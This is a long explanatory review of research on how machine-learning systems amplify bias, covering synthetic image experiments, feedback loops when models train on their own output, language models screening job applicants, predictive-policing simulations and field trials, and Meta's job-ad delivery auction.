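Photographs of people cooking differ in many ways, which makes causes hard to isolate. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built an artificial problem in which they controlled the skew exactly. They randomly sorted the categories in standard sets of small images into two classes, "positive" and "negative", and then inverted some of the images. Inversion stood in for a group attribute such as gender. It was unrelated to the content of the picture and easy for a system to detect.

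In a typical run, the researchers inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. A system that used only inversion to classify the images would be right 80% of the time, but it would label every inverted image negative, turning an 80% association in the data into a 100% association in its predictions. How much a real system exaggerates the association depends on how difficult the intended task is for it.

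Hall and colleagues varied one thing at a time, mostly using networks of up to 110 layers:

| What they varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Skew in the data | None with no skew. It generally grew with the skew, until the skew was close to its maximum |
| Size of the model | High for models that were too small, lowest in the middle, then higher again |
| Number of training images | Highest at intermediate sizes, lower with very few images or very many |
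| Length of training | Strongest early on, then a gradual decline and a slight rise near the end |
| Overconfidence | A weak link: among larger models, the more overconfident ones amplified more |

Amplification peaks early because inversion is easier to learn than the difference between, say, two kinds of animal, so the system learns it first. The researchers tested this explanation by swapping the roles, making inversion the answer and the picture's content the group, and the early peak turned into early dampening. In another experiment, they blended two photographs into one, with one image giving the class and the other the group, and varied the strength of each. The system dampened the skew when the class image was clearer and amplified it when the group image clearly dominated.

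This fits the stethoscope example. A system relies on group membership when that is the easiest feature to detect. In a real application, the developer often can't choose how detectable group membership is, and may not be able to measure this without building a system that predicts people's race or sex.

The settings that gave the best accuracy were close to, but not the same as, those that gave the least amplification. For weight decay, which penalizes large weights in a model, the value that minimized amplification was nearly three times the value that maximized accuracy, so an engineer who tunes only for accuracy would miss it. Hall and colleagues tested only two-way image classification with artificial groups, so these relationships may not hold for CVs or loan files.

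### Is bias only a data problem?

These experiments bear on a public argument from June 2020. Researchers had released PULSE, a system that turns a blurred face into a sharp one, and a user showed that it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange that followed.

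Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, objected that dataset bias does not account for all the harms. Others pointed out that some systems amplify any skew in their data. LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause, and that the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system also contribute. But he maintained that data is the primary source of bias in modern systems because they learn their features from raw input, whereas older systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand.

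One of his critics, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, argued that the objective alone could change the faces a system produces. Suppose a blurred picture could equally well come from any of ten people, seven with light skin (brightness 1) and three with dark skin (brightness 0). A system that minimizes squared error outputs the average, 0.7. One that minimizes absolute error outputs the median, 1. El Mhamdi expected absolute error to produce more dark faces. In this example it produces a lighter face, but the result still supports his general point, since the two objectives give different outputs from the same data.

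Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) made the fuller case against relying on better data. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarizes her argument, a "data fix" requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will matter and to have complete, reliable labels for them, and developers seldom have both. Hooker also pointed to design choices that affect accuracy for groups with few examples, such as how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to prevent anyone from recovering an individual's record from the model.

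The experiments support Hooker on the main question. Hall and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed amplification by altering the model's depth, width and training time. Wang and Russakovsky nearly eliminated amplification in COCO without changing the data or retraining the model. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that data explains the size of the skew in a system's output.

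LeCun's narrower claim has some support too. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, a dataset with no skew produced no amplification under any setting. The data determined the direction of the errors, while the model and the threshold determined their size. LeCun also recommended making the categories equally frequent in training, which is sensible if the developer knows which categories matter, but Hooker doubts that developers do.

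*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that, in simplified linear models, training can amplify bias even when two groups supply the same number of examples. The paper uses "bias" in a different sense, to mean the gap between the groups in how large a model's errors are. It compares the gap in one shared model with the gap between two separate models, each trained on its own group. If the separate models have errors of 2 and 3, and the shared model has errors of 2 and 5, the gap has grown from 1 to 3, a threefold amplification. The paper also finds that a larger model does not always close the gap, and that stopping the training early sometimes helps. The groups in the theory still differ in other ways, such as how varied their data are, so the result does not show that bias can arise from identical data.

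### Models that train on their own output

The next step is to put the model's outputs back into its training data. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a photo site where some users write their own tags and others accept tags a model suggests. The company later collects all the tagged photos and trains a new model on them. Each round adds some examples labeled by people and some labeled by the current model.

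Their main theorem limits how far this can go, as a short calculation illustrates. Suppose each training run adds at most δ to whatever skew is in the data, and a fraction q of the new labels comes from the model. In the long run, the data's excess skew, x, has to equal the part that the model contributes, so x = q(x + δ). The model's own excess, x + δ, is then δ/(1 − q). The final excess is at most twice that of the first model if the model supplies half of the new labels, and at most five times if it supplies 80%. A steady supply of human labels therefore keeps the skew from growing out of control, provided that δ is small.

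Taori and Hashimoto then ran the loop with real image classifiers. In the first experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, nine times as many as any other category. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" answers had risen by 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this shift, although it was small here.

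The second experiment used imSitu, with activities for which between 60% and 80% of the images showed women. Here the numbers were far larger:

| Stage | Share of "female" answers |
|---|---|
| Labels in the original data | 70% |
| First model, before any feedback | 90% |
| After 16 rounds, half of new labels from the model | 95% |
| After 16 rounds, 80% of new labels from the model | 97% |

The feedback loop increased the bias, and activities with a male skew shifted toward men in the same way. But 20 of the 27 points came from the first training run, before any feedback. The theorem gives no useful limits here, because they exceed 100% when δ is 20 points.

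The dog labels stayed stable while the gender labels shifted, and Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to some models behaving like samplers. Given an ambiguous picture, these models give each answer about as often as it appeared in training, instead of always giving the most likely one. A network that has fitted its training examples very closely can do this without being designed to, because it copies the label of whichever training example the new picture resembles. This explanation is in slight tension with Hall and colleagues' finding that the largest models amplified bias more than medium-sized ones. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither team resolves the discrepancy.

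Language models allow a direct test, since the user can choose how they produce text. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences that another program had scored for toxicity, then fed its completions back into the training data for 13 rounds. Toxicity stayed at 14.5% when the model sampled its words and fell to 11.5% when it searched for the most probable sentence. The original data stood at 23%, so the loop under search moved the model further from its data, though in a direction most people would welcome. However, the average number of quotation marks, which they used as a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 under search and only from 0.4 to 0.6 under sampling. Deliberately overtraining the model reduced the 5.7 to 0.8 but made the model much worse at predicting new text.

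Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed several kinds of model over many generations. They found that training on earlier models' output could reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups, even when the first dataset was unbiased. They also proposed using the same mechanism to offset past discrimination by deliberately choosing the data that trains the next generation.

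Results for newer language models are mixed. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes experiments in which language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, using Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with occupation and gender. Gender disparities grew even as the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved. The effect was strongest when each model trained on its own output. Developers watch perplexity for signs of model collapse, the loss of quality that comes from training on synthetic text, but perplexity can worsen only after disparities have grown, or improve while they are growing.

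*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed three generations of training examples written by Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. It cites an earlier experiment in which repeated text continuation amplified bias by 15% to 30%. In its own experiment, bias moved toward a level characteristic of the model, regardless of where it started. If that holds more widely, recursive generation will increase mild bias and reduce severe bias. But three generations of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, and growth toward a fixed level looks the same as runaway growth until it levels off.

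### Language models choosing between applicants

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six openly available language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 332,044 job advertisements posted on an Indian government portal between 2020 and 2022. For each advertisement, they asked every model which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. They then repeated the question with the candidates named in the reverse order.

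| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite-3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 87.3% | 99.2% |

The first column alone is a poor measure of prejudice. It ranges from near-total exclusion of women to a strong preference for them, but the second column suggests that Ministral was responding to the order of the names and hardly at all to gender. Averaged over both orders, Ministral's choices are close to even, while Granite, Llama-3 and Gemma chose the woman at least 70% of the time. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude in their summary that most models tend to favor men. This is hard to support as a statement about overall callback rates, because three of the six models favored men with the first order and only two with the second.

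Their results on which jobs went to women are more informative. They adjusted each model's cutoff so that it chose women for exactly half of the advertisements, then compared the two halves. Between 21% and 38% of the women's callbacks would have had to move to a different occupation to match the men's distribution across occupations. Most models also picked women for the jobs with lower advertised pay. The gap was about 9% for Llama-3.1 and 57% for Ministral, but Llama-3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Only 36% of the advertisements stated a salary.

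About 2% of the advertisements specified a man or a woman, and the models usually followed that preference. Llama-3.1 chose a man for 87% of the advertisements that specified a man and a woman for 90% of those that specified a woman. Its choices also changed with the personality that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to adopt. It chose women 11% of the time with a disagreeable personality and more than 95% of the time with one very open to experience.

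A forced choice between two people who differ only in title isolates the effect of gender, but real screening involves CVs, and employers seldom have to choose between otherwise identical candidates. The experiment also can't show whether the models reproduce or amplify the skew in their training text, because it doesn't measure that skew. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi review earlier, smaller audits, which had mixed results. One found that language models rated women and racial minorities more highly for teaching jobs, and another found no gender or racial bias across three occupations.

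Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5, in August and September 2025. They invented 24 Italian graduates under 35, half of them women and half men, and asked GPT-5 three times for each one what job would suit them, in which industry, and which three adjectives described them. They found no significant gender difference in the jobs (p = 0.27) or the industries (p = 0.38), but with only 72 answers, this is weak evidence that no difference exists. The model suggested human resources work to women five times and to men once, and a larger sample would be needed to tell whether that was chance.

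The adjectives did differ. Words such as "empathetic" and "supportive" made up 27 of the women's 108 adjectives and 11 of the men's, while words about leadership made up 13 of the women's and 25 of the men's. Ullasci and colleagues report p = 0.002, which somewhat overstates the certainty because the test treats the three adjectives in each answer, and the three answers about each invented person, as independent. Still, the pattern is plausible, and a recruiter who read the descriptions without the job titles might well rank the candidates differently.

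### People who see the output

Employers often leave the final decision to a recruiter, who may correct a skewed recommendation or adopt it.

In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (Nature Human Behaviour), Glickman and Sharot tested this with a task that had a right answer. Volunteers briefly saw a group of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were more happy or more sad overall. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on those answers, and it chose "sad" about 65% of the time. As with the nurses, the network had little information in the hard cases and favored the more common label. New volunteers who saw the network's answers then shifted toward "sad". When people saw other people's answers instead, the bias did not build up in the same way.

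The 1,401 participants across the series often underestimated how much the system had influenced them. An accurate system improved their judgments, so the influence isn't harmful in itself. In a more realistic test, Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which mostly drew them as white men. Afterwards, the participants were more likely to pick a white man as the person who looked like a financial manager.

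Search engines can have a similar effect on hiring choices. In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first found that an image search for "person" returned more men in countries with greater gender inequality. This is a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways. They then ran an experiment using occupations that few people know, such as peruker (a wigmaker), and showed volunteers search results with either mostly men or a more even mix. People who had seen mostly men were more inclined to think that a man would do such work, and to choose a man for the job. Using unfamiliar occupations helped to rule out existing opinions, but the effect might be smaller for familiar ones such as nurse or engineer.

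In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues found stronger gender associations in online images than in online text for the same occupations and social roles. They then randomly assigned people to search for occupations using either images or text, and those who used images held more strongly gendered views afterwards. In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (2025), they found that women appeared younger than men in images across a large range of occupations. When ChatGPT wrote CVs, it made women younger and less experienced, and when it rated CVs, it gave higher marks to older men.

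The experiment closest to actual recruitment is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. They asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for 16 kinds of job, with or without advice that appeared to come from an AI system. The candidates included white and non-white men with equal qualifications. Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose the two groups at about the same rate. When the advice was strongly biased, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases, whichever group it favored. The participants were not filling real vacancies and would never have to work with the people they chose, so professional recruiters may resist biased advice more. Still, the result suggests that human review may be a weak safeguard against biased AI recommendations.

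None of these experiments runs a whole feedback loop, from data to decisions and back to data, with real employers or customers. The steps they leave out mostly involve what people do after the decisions.

| Experiment | Links it runs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues; Hall and colleagues | Data to model | Everything after the model's answer |
| Taori and Hashimoto | Data to model, and model output to later models | How many users accept the tags, and that tags don't change what people photograph |
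| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* | Model output to later models | That developers train on such text without correcting it |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Model to recommendation | That recruiters follow the advice and their hires enter later data |
| Glickman and Sharot | Human answers to model, and model to human answers | That the shifted answers train another model |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Search results to hiring choices | That inequality causes the skewed results, and that the choices feed back into them |
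| Wilson and colleagues | Advice to shortlisting | That a real system would give such advice, and that the shortlists train its successor |

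## Predictive policing: simulations on crime records and a field trial

Police software can complete the feedback loop, which the hiring and image experiments show only in part, because whatever officers find on patrol goes back into its records. Researchers have simulated this loop with data from several cities, and the Los Angeles police tried one system on real patrols.

### How the software scores a block

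The best-documented system is PredPol. According to The Markup (2021), an American news site, professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and estimates how much crime to expect in each one. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the formula:

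score = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate, μ, reflects how much crime the box usually has. Each recent crime adds a temporary increase to this rate, on the theory that burglars tend to return to places they know. θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how quickly it fades.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. Box A has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day and had burglaries yesterday and a week ago, which add 0.027 and 0.015, for a score of 0.092. Box B has a background rate of 0.06 and no recent crime, so its score is 0.06 and the patrol goes to A. After three weeks with no new crime, A's score drops to 0.055, below B's.

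In hot-spot policing, the older and simpler practice, analysts map recent crimes, giving last night's burglary no more weight than last month's, and send patrols where the crimes are densest.

PredPol's makers stress that its formula uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, not race. But the formula has no term for how the police learned of a crime. An offense an officer noticed because the software sent him there raises the score as much as one a resident phoned in.

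### What police records measure

Arrest figures can change enormously when patrols change. Isaac cites research on arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York, which rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed strategy. The unit that patrols public housing went from none of these arrests to 3,769, while the transit police's total fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Marijuana smoking is unlikely to have shifted from the subway to public housing by that much, so a system trained on these arrests would have learned the department's choices about where to look.

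However, most recorded crime is reported to police rather than discovered by them. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. This is the main defense of systems like PredPol, which concentrate on burglary and car theft.

Victims' reports depend on the police too, though less directly. In research that Isaac cites, a city with 10% more officers per resident had a household theft reporting rate about 1.5% higher. Another study estimated that Milwaukee's minority neighborhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

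### Drug crime in Oakland

Much of the debate started with a simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with actual crimes, which is normally impossible. They chose drug offenses because a national health survey collects data on drug use. They combined the survey with an artificial population matching Oakland's residents to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

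On the maps, estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, varying mostly with population density, while recorded drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it would have flagged. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. The simulated patrols did not alter the records in this run, so the result shows that the algorithm can reproduce a skew in the data but does not test for a feedback loop.

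To simulate the feedback loop, they assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The 20% is an assumption, and how realistic it is depends on what officers do when they arrive. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh that targeted serious violent offenses, partly because reports of them depend less on whether police are nearby. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. Such patrols would add almost nothing to the arrest records, whereas a campaign against drug possession could easily add more than 20%.

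Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime or train on arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data covered all recorded drug incidents, including those without an arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drugs because an independent estimate of drug use existed. Critics also said that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors in private or social settings. Isaac adds that PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes the company predicted in emails to the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013.

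Lum argues more broadly that any skew in police records will carry over into the forecasts. That seems right, but the size of the skew in Oakland is specific to drug offenses, where police have unusually wide discretion, and can't be generalized to burglary.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studies a system trained only on what victims report, the case that PredPol's defenders prefer. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes results by district. Across districts in the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of a crime, and 13% to 33% of victims told the police.

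Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes to match the survey, then removed the unreported ones. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model picked 50 one-kilometer squares as hot spots.

In the district of Usaquén, 13% of victims report crimes, so a square with 10 crimes would produce 1.3 reports on average. In Kennedy, 28% report them, so a square with only 5 crimes would produce 1.4 reports on average and rank higher.

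The model using complete data found about the right number of hot spots everywhere. The model using reported crime found only 20% of the correct number in Usaquén, which had the highest victimization rate in the city, and 126% in Kennedy. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A simple moving average had the same fault, so the aftershock formula did not cause it.

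Dividing each square's score by its district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong squares. A square in Usaquén with 8 crimes will produce one report on average, but chance may make it none or two, and dividing by the reporting rate of 0.13 turns those into estimates of 0 or 15 crimes. A proper correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more modest step, flagging areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with areas that have similar crime patterns, but this does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

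Patrols in the Bogotá simulation did not affect the crime records, so the misallocation came entirely from differences in who reports crime and would persist without any feedback. It is hard to predict which group would lose out elsewhere. Isaac cites American research in which non-white victims were less likely to call the police, while Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate, at 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

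### Hot spots from random crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. Police recorded about 30% of crimes by default, and the chance of recording was higher in squares where PredPol's formula gave a high score. A feedback loop was visible by the tenth simulated day. By day 48, the squares had split into heavily and lightly policed groups, though crime was still equally likely everywhere.

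In the simulations by Chapman and colleagues, hot spots appeared only when the formula was combined with records generated by police patrols. When patrols generated no records, the same formula correctly treated the random crime as background. Hot spots also didn't appear when residents reported a lot and patrols added little. The control run without patrol records makes it hard to accept fully their conclusion that the choice of model can create a biased loop by itself, because the formula assumes that crime clusters.

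The 2026 Baltimore study raises a further objection, that the concentration of police might come from limited resources. If a force can patrol only ten areas, those ten will receive all the police even when the model ranks every area the same. Chapman and colleagues' simulation used a sliding scale, with the most extra recording for squares two standard deviations above the average score. But the objection is still relevant because the scale is relative, so the top squares receive the extra attention however small the differences between squares.

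To make the simulation more realistic, they based one run on real records from Hackney, a London borough that the paper places in Kent. The results settled little because each square had too few crimes for the model to work properly.

### Baltimore: PredPol against hot-spot policing

These simulations don't compare predictive software with hot-spot maps, which a police chief would need to know when choosing between them. A force that rejects the software will usually keep its maps, which draw on the same crime records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues made this comparison in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using Baltimore's published crime data.

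They tested PredPol against two versions of hot-spot policing. Both use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on the map for every past crime and adds the bumps up. One version uses only the previous month of crime records, as in ordinary practice. The other starts with a full year of records, like PredPol.

The simulation began on January 1, 2019 and ran for 300 days:

1. The algorithm assigns officers to neighborhoods on the basis of the records so far.
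2. The day's real crimes take place. Each officer in a neighborhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers detect 75% and three detect 87.5%.
3. Detected crimes join the records. In half of the settings, residents also report 40% of all crimes, wherever they live.

Semsar and colleagues repeated this with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each of these eight settings 20 times.

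They measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected, and unfairness in four ways. Two measures compare Black and White neighborhoods, classified by their largest racial group. The first is the difference in the average share of police that a neighborhood receives. The second compares the average ratio of a neighborhood's share of police to its share of crime. For example, a neighborhood with 4% of the police and 2% of the crime has a ratio of 2. The other two measures ignore race and use the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly police, or police relative to crime, are spread over individual neighborhoods. The coefficient is 0 when every neighborhood has the same amount and approaches 1 when one neighborhood has everything.

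The racial and neighborhood measures can change independently. If two Black neighborhoods have 40% and 10% of the police, and two White neighborhoods have the same shares, the racial gap is zero and the Gini coefficient across neighborhoods is 0.3. If all the officers in each pair are then sent to the neighborhood that had 40%, the coefficient rises to 0.5 and the racial gap stays at zero.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest neighborhood gaps in six settings and the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. Hot-spot policing with one month of data had the largest neighborhood gaps in all eight settings. With a year of data, hot-spot policing was more accurate and had smaller neighborhood gaps, but it usually had the largest racial gap.

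The trends were less favorable to PredPol. This table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each gap widened over the run:

| Gap | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, one year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between races, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between races, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's gaps also tended to widen fastest, except for the racial gap in police share, which usually changed faster under the one-month hot-spot method. The gaps generally changed most slowly under the year-long method. PredPol gives recent crimes more weight, so this roughly matches the urn model, in which discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop. By the last day, the year-long method was the most accurate in six of the eight settings, so the 300-day averages could mislead a city choosing software for ten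 years.

Racial gaps sometimes shrank, but Semsar and colleagues found that in those cases police were never moving toward the group that started with more of them. If Black neighborhoods start with more officers and the trend is toward White ones, the gap has to close before it can open in the other direction, so a simulation that stops early will show an improvement. The researchers suspect that many of the improvements arose this way. They chose not to extend the runs to find out, because real crime patterns shift over longer periods and would obscure the effect of the loop. New clusters of reported crime can also draw officers away from an old hot spot for a while, before officers concentrate again around the new one.

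The type of crime used for training mattered as much as the algorithm. When trained on aggravated assaults, PredPol moved officers toward Black neighborhoods. Of the ten neighborhoods it most often over-policed (gave a larger share of police than their share of crime), all but Downtown were Black. When it was trained on all crimes, it moved officers toward White neighborhoods in most settings, and the neighborhoods it most often over-policed were mainly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Despite this trend, Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

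The study's weakest assumption is that every neighborhood reports crime at the same rate, and the Bogotá work shows that this assumption matters. The simulation also treats the city's records as complete and accurate, although Baltimore's police had a long history of aggressive tactics in Black neighborhoods, and it assumes that patrols don't deter crime. Most of the comparisons count the settings in which a method did better but give little indication of how much better. The finding that PredPol was fairer than hot-spot policing may therefore not hold for real patrols, but the study does undermine the common assumption that dropping the software would end the feedback loop.

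### The Los Angeles trial

Only one field experiment has compared arrests by race under the two approaches. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed this trial, which ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the result because they had co-founded PredPol and were its directors, as they disclose in the published version.

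Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or the division's crime analyst, chosen at random each day, and the officers didn't know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Excluding days when the analyst was away, the trial had 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

| Share of arrests among the three groups | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
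|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70), and total arrests did not differ significantly either. But the comparison covers whole divisions, and only about 6% of the arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a large effect there would barely have changed the totals.

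Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, adjusted for the unequal number of days in one division. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasting, because the algorithm's boxes also had about twice as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on analyst and algorithm days in two divisions, and lower on algorithm days in the third. Their explanation is reasonable if reports reflect actual crime equally well in every box, an assumption that fails in Bogotá.

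The racial makeup of arrests inside the boxes also did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.40), though there were few arrests. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests in boxes, Black people accounted for 70% of these arrests on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 11 points on that 6-point difference, so the data are compatible with no effect or a substantial one.

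The trial could not have detected a runaway loop, even a strong one. The two methods alternated in the same divisions, so whatever police recorded on an algorithm day was also available to the analyst the next morning. Testing for a loop would require separate areas, each with its own records, over a much longer period than the five to eight months each division took part. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial measured who was arrested, not whether patrols became more concentrated.

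The field trial also compares the software with a human analyst, who may be biased too. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were fair, and that they have no data on stops and searches. They are pessimistic about systems trained on arrests or on offenses where officers have more discretion, so their view is closer to Lum and Isaac's than one would expect from the public argument.

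### Records from unlawful policing

All of these studies account for crimes missing from the records but otherwise accept the records as given. Some departments have also produced records through discriminatory or dishonest conduct. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford examined this problem in 2019 in three case studies, which Akpinar and colleagues summarize. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they found documented patterns of biased policing against Latino residents, and evidence that the resulting data may have reached PredPol in Mesa and another system, RTMDx, in Glendale. They couldn't confirm this because the departments had not disclosed which data they used. They also documented police discouraging victims from filing complaints to make serious crime look rarer.

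The harm from falsified crime records depends partly on how they were falsified. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Brantingham, who altered a crime dataset by 2% to 20%. Deleting crimes had little effect on PredPol's parameters until many were deleted, but adding crimes shifted the parameters noticeably at 10%. Invented or inflated offenses may therefore distort forecasts more readily than suppressed ones, though forecasts for a single neighborhood could react quite differently from citywide parameters.

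### What deployed systems predicted

Few outsiders have seen the predictions that police received. The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo obtained millions of PredPol's predictions because the company had left them on an unsecured server. After discarding doubtful cases, the two outlets analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and January 2021.

The most-targeted areas had larger Black and Latino populations than their jurisdictions as a whole. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median or none. The same was true of Black residents in four jurisdictions and Latino residents in seven. Low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. The disparities were often larger when the reporters looked at smaller units. In 78% of the majority-white areas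 they could examine block by block, the predictions clustered on the blocks where more Black and Latino people lived.

This is strong evidence of unequal targeting, but it compares the predictions with where people live, so it doesn't show how far they departed from real crime. The pattern resembled existing racial disparities in arrests, which is consistent with the software reproducing those disparities. The audit could look for a feedback loop only in the 11 departments that released arrest data, and it found no evidence of one there. Arrests in a predicted area were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one. The reporters had almost no records of whether officers followed the predictions, and if officers mostly ignored them, no loop could have formed.

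The Markup reports that a 2018 study led by a PredPol founder estimated that the company's algorithm would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much police patrol as white residents. The researchers devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive said it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

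Predictive policing spread quickly in the 2010s. Isaac cites a 2016 survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces were using predictive systems or considering them. Los Angeles, where police began exploring the idea in 2008, dropped PredPol in spring 2020. The usable predictions for 20 of the 38 audited jurisdictions end before January 2021. These figures are too old to show how widely police use such software in 2026. But Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore, whose police adopted predictive tools around 2018, now uses AI in law enforcement more than before.

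## Field experiments on who is shown job advertisements

Experiments on advertising are much easier to arrange than experiments on policing, because a researcher can buy an ad for a real job, tell the platform to show it to men and women alike, and then read the platform's report on who saw it. The advertiser chooses who may see an ad (targeting), and the platform chooses which of those people actually see it (delivery). If the targeting is neutral but the audience is skewed, the skew arose during delivery.

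### How the auction picks an audience

Each time someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta, which owns both, runs an automatic auction among the ads that could fill the next space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

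The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a particular person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Ad quality is a score for the ad's content. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids on their behalf for each person.

Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for a job ad and, for simplicity, that ad quality is zero. Meta predicts that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women will click, so the ad is worth 12 cents when shown to a man and 10 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 11 cents for everybody, the job ad wins every auction for male viewers and none for female viewers. The auctions turn a difference of 0.2 percentage points in predicted click rates into the complete exclusion of women, much as the hiring company's cutoff did with differences in scores.

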